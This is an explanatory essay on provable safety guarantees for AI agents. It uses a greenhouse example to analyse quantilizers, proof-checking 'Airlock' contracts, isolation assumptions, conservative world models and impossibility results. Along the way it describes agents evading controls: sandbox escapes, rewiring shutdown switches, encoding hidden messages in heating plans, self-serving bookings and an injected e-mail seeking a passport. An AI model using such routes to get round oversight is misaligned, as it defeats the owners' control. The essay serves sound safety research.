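Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base behaviour. Suppose one in a thousand of the gardener's plans blocks the vents, and each blockage counts as a cost of 1. The base behaviour's expected cost is then 0.001, and with q = 0.01 the quantilizer's is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The greenhouse could reach this bound. Blocking the vents saves money, so all the plans that do it may be among the cheapest 1%, where they make up a tenth of the choices. An agent that always picked the cheapest plan might block the vents every time.

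Unlike a list of forbidden actions, this bound covers harms that nobody has thought of, provided that the gardener's plans rarely cause them. But someone has to know that they are rare, and a tenth is a high bound for a decision that the agent makes every night. If the choices are independent, the chance of at least one blockage in a week can be as high as 52%. Lowering the bound to 0.001 per night requires q = 1, which means copying the gardener. The bound also assumes that a plan does the same harm no matter who chose it. This assumption may fail when a thousand agents simultaneously follow a plan that is harmless when a gardener follows it once.

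### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), an October preprint, takes the checkpoint much further by requiring the agent to attach a machine-checkable proof to every action it requests. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The idea is from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety.

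In the running example for the Airlock, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels that an agreed AI judge has rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agency earns €300 when the trip is complete. In the sample session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement the agent would have to prove is false, and the booking fails. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, and when it asks again, it gets the same recorded 5. Later it receives an e-mail with instructions to send the passport to a strange address, and no proof exists for that either. The Airlock doesn't need to recognize the conflict of interest or the malicious e-mail to block these actions.

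To state what the agent has to prove, let C be the condition that the contract protects and v what the agent can see of the current state. Each tool comes with a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that state s′ might occur at some moment while the tool runs with input i from state s. The agent has to prove that, for every state s that satisfies C and looks like v,

some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C

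The first half of the statement rules out actions that the model doesn't cover at all, which would otherwise satisfy the second half vacuously. The second half covers every outcome in the model, including states halfway through the action. The Airlock writes the statement itself, because an agent that could choose what to prove might choose something easier.

Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is hard, so the Airlock can enforce conditions that no program could decide in general. It can also allow more actions than a fixed rule does. A cap of €600 per night would keep the family within budget, but it would reject a first night at €900 followed by two at €500, even though the agent can prove that each of those bookings respects the total. Ciliberto and colleagues show that, relative to the models and to what the agent can see, no weaker requirement on single actions would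 be safe.

The greenhouse owner could gain from this too. Instead of banning crates, the contract could require

heater power limit ≤ 15 K × current heat loss

With crates against the vents, the limit falls to 1,500 W, which is enough for a 5 °C night and safe if the weather turns warm. The agent would have to prove that the vents are clear before going back to 3,000 W. This works only if the tool models correctly describe how crates affect heat loss.

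The world keeps changing while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock repeatedly runs its own *control step*, which can wait, correct something or end the contract. The agent's proof must still be valid after a stated number of these steps. The control step also handles the passage of time, which Schneider's checkpoint couldn't. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget of €1,000, the jobs cost €60 an hour, and shutting them down takes up to ten minutes. The contract must then always keep €10 in reserve so that the control step can stop the jobs before the money runs out.

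### Seven assumptions

The guarantee rests on seven assumptions, which Ciliberto and colleagues label A1 to A7:

- **A1, sound checking.** If the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true.
- **A2, coverage.** The model of each tool includes every state that can really occur while the tool runs, including changes that the tool doesn't cause.
- **A3, initialization and control.** The control step starts the contract in a state that satisfies C, and never breaks C itself.
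- **A4, execution integrity.** The Airlock follows its algorithm, and the action it runs is the one whose proof it checked.
- **A5, fidelity.** The Airlock's records remain a true description of the world.
- **A6, adequacy.** If the records are true and satisfy C, the world is safe.
- **A7, isolation.** The agent affects the protected system only through actions that the Airlock runs on its behalf.

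A1 to A4 together imply that the *records* satisfy C at every moment, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. Each action starts in a state that satisfies C, its proof covers every state in the model, and the model covers every state that can occur, so C still holds when the next action starts. A5 and A6 extend this result from the records to the world, bridging the gap that Zave and Jackson described between a specification and a requirement.

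A payment ledger shows how this can work. Before the Airlock asks a payment provider to allow a charge, it enters the maximum amount in the ledger. For every payment,

actual charge ≤ limit given to the provider ≤ amount in the ledger

The total charged across all payments is at most the ledger total, which C keeps at or below €2,000. The bound on charges by the ledger total depends on the provider respecting its limits. No restriction on the agent can guarantee that, just as none can guarantee the weather in the greenhouse.

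### How isolation takes the agent out of the argument

A2 and A5 have to hold no matter what the agent does while a tool runs. If the agent can reach the crates while the Airlock is adjusting the heater, the heater model has to include the possibility that the crates move.

Ciliberto and colleagues solve this by comparing two situations. In one, a tool runs while an agent α is also running. In the other, the same tool runs with the same input, but none of the agent's processes is active. Other people, outside services and the weather are present in both. Write E^α for the changes of state that can occur in the first situation and E• for those in the second. The isolation lemma is that, under A7,

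if E^α(i, s, s′), then E•(i, s, s′)

Any effect that occurs with an isolated agent could also occur without it. The proof deletes the agent's steps from a run one at a time. Under A7, each of these steps leaves the world, the records and the running tool unchanged, and what everything else can do next doesn't depend on the agent's thinking. The remaining steps therefore still form a possible run that ends in the same state.

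Engineers can then test and model the tools with no agent running, and the results hold for any agent. The main theorem combines the lemma with the other assumptions to show that the world is safe at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, for every agent and every sequence of requests and proofs. The owner can therefore replace the greenhouse agent with a far more capable one without anyone redoing the proof. In the terms used for hedged laws, an isolated agent is no longer a disturbing factor.

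### What fails without isolation

Appendix F of the preprint traces what happens if the agent can also act directly, without going through the Airlock. Suppose the greenhouse contract requires clear vents and the agent pushes a crate against one while the control step is running. Which assumption fails depends on the records:

- If the records still show clear vents, they no longer describe the world, and fidelity (A5) fails.
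- If a camera updates the records to "blocked", C is broken. Either the model left this possibility out, so that coverage (A2) fails, or the model included it, so that the control step couldn't be sure of preserving C and A3 fails.
- If the records show only that the Airlock has moved no crates, they are true and satisfy C, but the vents are blocked anyway. Adequacy (A6) fails.

Expanding the models to include everything the agent might do directly is not a practical fix. If the agent might block a vent at any time, no action has only safe outcomes, so the Airlock has to reject every request. The agent would then never get to heat the greenhouse, even if the control step could keep it safe. A bigger model of the state also doesn't help when the agent changes the world without changing the records.

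Ciliberto and colleagues add that isolation is sufficient but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to something if the models cover all the effects of that access and C still holds under them. For instance, the greenhouse agent could adjust the blinds freely if no position can lead to overheating.

### Isolation is itself a shielding condition

Assumption A7 is a shielding condition, entirely about what the agent can do. If it stops holding, the theorem remains true but no longer applies. The preprint describes the guarantees as resting on assumptions that don't mention the agent, which is true of A1 to A6 once the isolation lemma is in place, but not of A7.

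A7 is also indefinite, because it rules out any influence "through any channel" and gives files, network connections, shared memory and messages only as examples. To put it into practice, engineers replace it with a definite list. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a sandbox with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords, and no network connection except, if the contract allows it, to the company that runs the AI model. Every item on such a list works only if somebody has configured it correctly, and the whole list depends on hardware that can fail to keep programs apart, as happened with Rowhammer.

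An agent that shares a processor with the Airlock can put the condition at risk just by computing, because heavy computation slows the Airlock down. The lemma allows this slowdown only if equally slow runs were already possible without the agent. The preprint allows for short pauses between the Airlock's operations, but the models then have to include everything that could change during the longest pause.

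Engineers cannot always justify isolation once and then rely on it for every agent. A mathematical proof of isolation would carry over to new agents, but only within the limits of its hardware model. A test record carries over less well, because a sandbox that has contained every agent so far may not contain one that knows more about sandboxes. METR and OpenAI both reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated test reached a real company's systems.

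Despite this objection, an Airlock helps the owner. Without one, the proof depends on the agent not finding any way to change the heat loss, add heat or falsify a reading. An Airlock makes all of these depend on one boundary, which the designers build themselves and can make as simple as they like. They can put the agent on a separate computer and let it send nothing but a number of watts. They can also monitor the boundary as they would any other assumption and keep physical limits behind it, such as wires that carry only 3 kW.

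Isolation can't prevent effects that travel through a permitted channel. A message that persuades the gardener to stack crates by the vents doesn't violate A7, because the Airlock sent it. The tool models would therefore have to cover the message's effect on the gardener. The preprint's example of a messaging tool records only which document went to whom, which is enough for a contract about who may see a passport but not for one about keeping the vents clear.

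### What the restrictions cost

Under Ciliberto and colleagues' scheme, an agent that can't find a proof can't act, even when the action is safe. A model that allows for events that can't really happen also blocks safe actions. Ciliberto and colleagues don't measure how much useful work an agent can still do, but they list what such a test would need to count, including proofs that arrive too late and the effort of writing the contract. They also insist that results report completed tasks alongside violations, so that a system that rejects everything doesn't count as a success.

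*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for a weaker check. In its system, an agent acts by writing short programs in the language Scala. Before a program runs, the compiler checks that it uses only the tools and data available at that point and returns the right kind of result. A program that fails this check doesn't run at all, so it can't stop halfway with only some of its changes made. In one example, a program would have subtracted 50 from a balance of 100 and then returned text where the caller expected a number. The compiler rejected it, so the balance didn't change.

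On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of answering difficult questions by searching documents, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the agent's programs, and the agent needed an average of 0.7 retries per question. On 392 customer-service and similar tasks, the agent solved 76%, about as many as an ordinary agent. This kind of check therefore seems to hinder the agent little. But it guarantees much less than a proof about outcomes, because a program that sets the heater to 3,000 W has the right type even if the vents are blocked. Zhao and colleagues also have to trust the compiler, the system that runs the code, and the surrounding program that decides which tools are available.

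Keeping the agent away from the crates forgoes the 15 kWh they would have saved the greenhouse on each ten-hour night at 5 °C. An agent that can't touch anything near the vents also can't sweep leaves off them, and no restriction on the agent will stop the wind, an uncontrollable event, from blowing leaves there. The owner could give the agent a tool that only removes things from the vents, and prove once that using it never lowers the heat loss. Otherwise the owner has to keep paying the gardener.

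## Do proposals for AI with mathematical safety guarantees meet the objection?

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI as requiring a world model that covers "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that matter to the safety specification. Where feasible, the model should allow for too many effects rather than too few. A greenhouse proof that treats heat loss as a constant, although the agent can block the vents with crates, doesn't meet this definition. The definition is hard to meet, though, because somebody has to know what the potential effects are.

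Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that the environment can react to an AI system. In their example, a self-driving car has covered a million miles safely. This record supports a low estimate of its failure rate only while other drivers behave as before, and they may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars. To account for people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person with a *set* of possible behaviours and writing a proof that covers every behaviour in the set. The proof then doesn't require a prediction of what a gardener will do, but the set has to include everything the agent might persuade the gardener to do.

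Proponents also answer the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for good models to exist. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the agent needs to predict the effects of only one plan that works, while the designers need a model that is right about every plan the agent might choose. Proponents also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit, though explicit assumptions can still be false.

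### Limits that no agent can break

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base safety on the fact that no agent, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They want every dangerous device, such as a DNA synthesizer, a drone or a chip that runs AI, to contain secure hardware that keeps the device from acting until it receives a proof of compliance. A terrorist group trying to make a virus would then fail at every stage. The design program would not output the design, the chips would not run an uncertified program, and the synthesizer would not start. The proofs are easy to check, since a checker for the proof language MetaMath takes about 300 lines of code.

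Tegmark and Omohundro write that a compliant chip can no more run forbidden code than the universe can operate a perpetual motion machine. But conservation of energy needs no maintenance, while a chip blocks forbidden code only as long as its parts stay in the right arrangement. In Cartwright's terms, the chip is a nomological machine, so it needs shielding from interference. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Intel's SGX as an existing product, and in 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from SGX with a cheap device on the memory bus.

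They don't claim to have solved this. Their list of open problems includes sensors with provably valid readings and a proof that a device will detect every physically possible attack. They propose devices that erase their keys when someone tampers with them, but note that an attacker could exploit this to disable the devices.

Physical law contributes very different amounts to the properties that people want:

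| Wanted property | What physical law supplies | What the proof also needs |
|---|---|---|
| No reply from a computer on the Moon within two seconds | Nothing travels faster than light | The computer really is on the Moon |
| No more than 3 kW of heat in the greenhouse | Energy is conserved | A limit on the wires, and no fuel, compost or sunshine |
| Nobody finds a 256-bit key by trying every one | Erasing information costs energy | A random key that nobody has copied, and a cipher without shortcuts |
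| Air below 40 °C | Heat flows from warm to cold | Limits on heater power, outdoor temperature and heat loss |
| No login without permission | Almost nothing | Correct software, sound hardware, and people who keep their passwords secret |
| No synthesis of dangerous viruses | Almost nothing | Knowledge of which sequences are dangerous, and an intact lock |

The key shows how strong a physical limit can be. At room temperature, an ordinary computer uses at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit. Erasing a single bit for each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys would take the Sun's entire output for more than 10²² years. But an attacker who reads the key from memory needs hardly any energy. Physics rules out trying every key, but whether other methods work depends on facts about the cipher, the computer and its users.

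Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety without a proof is an illusion. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can fail in some way, which a capable agent may find. This is right for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, because checking all its states amounts to a proof. If the axioms are incomplete, however, a safe system may lack a proof only because a premise is missing. For example, nobody can prove the 40 °C limit from the heat equation alone, but a greenhouse may still be safe if its agent can't reach the vents. For the same reason, a safety proof covers only situations in which its axioms hold.

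The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raised a different doubt, that a safety proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are reliable in ordinary conditions, and that effects such as quantum gravity don't matter to current AI systems. Supporters also limit their claims to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

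That limit excludes less than one might hope. Stacking crates against a vent requires no new physics, and neither did Rowhammer. Engineers had always known that charge leaks from memory cells, but they had missed a consequence of known physics in a particular arrangement of parts.

### A model that is conservative instead of exact

Critics, many of them with experience of formal verification, have raised several objections to these proposals since 2024, and supporters have published replies.

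The most basic objection is that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. Engineers formally checked software for the lander that put NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the landing itself would succeed. Supporters reply that a model need not be exact, only conservative. Let Real(s, a) be the set of states that can actually follow when the agent takes action a in state s, and Model(s, a) the set that the model allows. The model is conservative if

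Real(s, a) ⊆ Model(s, a) for every s and a

Every real course of events is then also possible in the model. So if everything possible in the model is safe, whatever really happens is safe too, however crude the model is.

The greenhouse owner can replace the assumption "the heat loss is 200 W/K" with "the heat loss is at least 50 W/K, and may change at any moment". When it is 40 °C inside and at most 25 °C outside, at least 15 × 50 = 750 W of heat escapes. A heater limited to 750 W therefore keeps the air below 40 °C wherever the agent puts its crates, as long as the other assumptions hold. The owner doesn't need to know how many crates there are or how well they insulate.

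The drawback is that clear vents reduce the warming by three quarters. The 750 W heater then warms the greenhouse by only 750/200 = 3.75 degrees, so on a 5 °C night the plants are at less than 9 °C instead of 20 °C.

The new guarantee still assumes a lower limit on heat loss that the agent can't pass. If the agent insulates the walls and cuts the heat loss to 20 W/K, the steady temperature on a 25 °C evening is 25 + 750/20 = 62.5 °C. The air starts at 25 °C and needs a megajoule for each degree of warming, so it passes 40 °C after about seven hours.

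So the reply answers the objection about exactness but not the one about unknown effects. Whether Model contains Real depends on the world, and Real includes whatever the agent can discover. The owner could secure the limit of 50 W/K by building a cooling pipe, out of the agent's reach, that always carries away that much heat. The model would then be conservative because of how the owner built the greenhouse, and someone would have to maintain the pipe.

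### Viruses, brains and machines in boxes

Critics also object that the worst threats are too complex to model. They argue that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell was a notable achievement.

Supporters answer that a narrower question is enough. A program could compare every protein that a sequence codes for with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any combination might let a virus in. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, since conservative models usually rule out some safe cases. This is a sensible way to reduce the problem, but the test is a definite clause, so it protects only against the mechanism it names. A sequence might instead code for a toxin, or someone might insert it into cells by another method. A simpler design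 accepts only sequences that a biosafety board has approved, which leaves most of the biology to the board instead of the proof.

Supporters of these proposals largely concede the objection for open-ended conversation and don't recommend the approach for chatbots. Where an agent must not send people hidden messages, some suggest giving it only tasks with a provably unique solution. The agent can then only give the answer or withhold it, so its choice conveys at most one bit. A heating plan with 24 hourly settings between 0 and 3,000 W can carry about 277 bits, enough for a message of about 35 characters.

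Critics also point out that a simulation needs data about its starting point. In 2024, researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and it took up 1.4 petabytes. The reply succeeds on this point, because proving bounds on an outcome requires only bounds on the starting conditions, not the exact data that an exact prediction would need. The greenhouse proof, for example, requires the air to start below 40 °C but doesn't depend on where each leaf is.

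Critics and supporters disagree more about whether AI will help in time. Critics accept that it will get better at proving theorems but see little evidence that it will build trustworthy models of biology or people before the danger arrives. Supporters expect AI to help with models and specifications too, for example by finding cases that a draft specification gets wrong. Agents have since written and verified whole programs such as lean-zip. This supports the expectation about proofs, which both sides shared, but is little evidence either way about models.

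The remaining objection is that a buyer can't tell whether the synthesizer they receive matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit, and a customer using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to build large systems from simple modules that are guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Provable tamper detection is still on Tegmark and Omohundro's list of open problems, so people will have to inspect the machines until someone solves it.

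### A guarantee for the next hour

A guarantee that covers less time can also be easier to obtain. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period. If nobody has verified it again by the end of that period, the system would shut down or switch to a safe mode.

This works well in the greenhouse. A 3 kW heater delivers 10.8 MJ in an hour, which warms the air by at most 10.8 degrees even if no heat escapes. Suppose a controller reads the thermometer every hour. If it shows 29 °C or less, the agent may use the full 3 kW for the next hour. Otherwise, the heater stays off for that hour. As long as the outside temperature is at most 25 °C, the air can't get above 39.8 °C during an hour of heating. During an hour without heating, it can't rise above its starting temperature or 25 °C, whichever is higher.

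The owner no longer needs a lower limit on the heat loss. On the 5 °C night, the agent may use all 3 kW and keep the plants at 20 °C. It may also stack crates to save energy, because the proof holds even with perfect insulation.

In exchange, the guarantee now depends on the thermometer and the switch, which the 750 W limit did not need from hour to hour. It also depends on how much heat the greenhouse can store. If much of the megajoule needed to warm the greenhouse by one degree goes into barrels of water, and the agent carries them outside, half a megajoule may warm the air by one degree. An hour at full power could then heat the air from 29 °C to over 50 °C. As before, there must be no other source of heat, and the heater must not stay hot after it is switched off.

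A short horizon therefore replaces assumptions that are hard to secure with others that may be easier to secure. A sealed thermometer and switch are easier to protect than every surface through which heat can escape. But the agent must also leave the safe mode intact, so the owner still has to make sure the agent hasn't rewired the switch.

Some systems have no simple safe mode. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

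### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some researchers argue that the whole project must fail because of limits on what can be computed. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) defines a superintelligent machine as a program that takes the state of the world as input, acts on the world, and can simulate any other program. Such a machine is *containable* if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it run otherwise.

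The proof uses a program that runs another program T on an input I and then harms people, so it does harm if and only if T halts on I. A checker that could tell whether each program will do harm could therefore also tell, for every T and I, whether T halts on I. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so no such checker exists.

The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that is right about every program. Designers can choose which programs to run and reject those they can't verify. A strategy that blocks some harmless programs along with the harmful ones would keep people safe, but it doesn't count as containment under the definition above.

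Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", very small programs that print as many symbols as possible before they halt. At the time, the record holder among programs with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether it could be beaten, because about 40 other programs were unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that it could not, with a machine-checked proof covering all of the nearly 17 trillion programs of that size. The general problem is still undecidable, but people settled every case in a class they had chosen.

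Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, but think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. Engineers can instead restrict the agent's output. If the agent asks for w watts and a separate controller passes on min(w, 3,000), the heater never gets more than 3,000 W, whatever program the agent runs. The controller doesn't have to predict whether that program halts or what the agent will ask for next.

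Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the broader claim that verifiably safe general AI can't exist. In this preprint, a safety property is any set of input-output behaviours that includes some programs' behaviour and excludes others'. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide such a property for every program. A theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot also rules out a verifier that handles every safety statement across all possible finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita uses this argument against a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to build only AI systems that are certain to halt, but accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system has a safety property, though the search may take impossibly long.

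Its main new result concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version of a program into the next. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and certain technical conditions hold, no algorithm can determine for every program whether Φ will change it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe.

Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions that do not follow. The first is that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will remain so. In the preprint's own example, "safe" means that the program gives an answer for every input, and Φ makes the program answer only when the input is 0. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right about them. The second conclusion is that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. But if every new version of the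 greenhouse agent has to send its requests through min(w, 3,000), the agent can keep changing forever without exceeding the limit. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though this limits self-improvement somewhat.

By another of its theorems, any verifier that accepts good evidence can be fooled forever. The theorem applies to verifiers that only observe a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs, since the program can misbehave on the others. But someone who reads the formula min(w, 3,000) can see that the result is at most 3,000 for every value of w without trying any. The preprint also argues that only another general AI could supervise a general AI adequately. But if the agent has to supply a proof, a proof checker of a few hundred lines can check it, even if the checker could never have found the proof itself.

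These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a universal safety checker, but they have little bearing on whether a world model is accurate. A robot might run a ten-line program that makes it stack crates against the vents whenever the temperature falls below 10 °C. Its behavior would be entirely predictable, and it would still break the condition on which the original 40 °C proof depends.

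### What has been built so far

The clearest practical successes are in software. In the 2010s, the US defence agency DARPA funded HACMS, a programme that rebuilt the software of a small drone and an unmanned helicopter, partly on seL4. Professional attackers who were given control of a less critical part of the software could not reach the flight controls. That result depended on the assumptions behind seL4, including that the hardware works correctly. It showed that the parts of the software were well separated, which doesn't guarantee that the aircraft won't crash. No capable AI agent was flying either aircraft.

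Dalrymple and colleagues mention hand-built world models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars in environments that engineers know or control. Their own eight examples are proposals, and some need much harder models than others. Translating code between programming languages needs a model of the program's inputs and what an attacker can do, while stabilizing the climate needs "a model of complex climate dynamics". They expect narrower products to be useful sooner, such as synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time.

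Under its revised plan, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is working mainly on tools for writing proofs. More work is needed to get from these tools to a guarantee for an AI system in use. In the greenhouse, the tools could verify a new controller every few minutes, or work out how much heating the owner would gain by securing a heat loss of 100 W/K instead of 50. But someone would still have to investigate what the agent can do to the walls.
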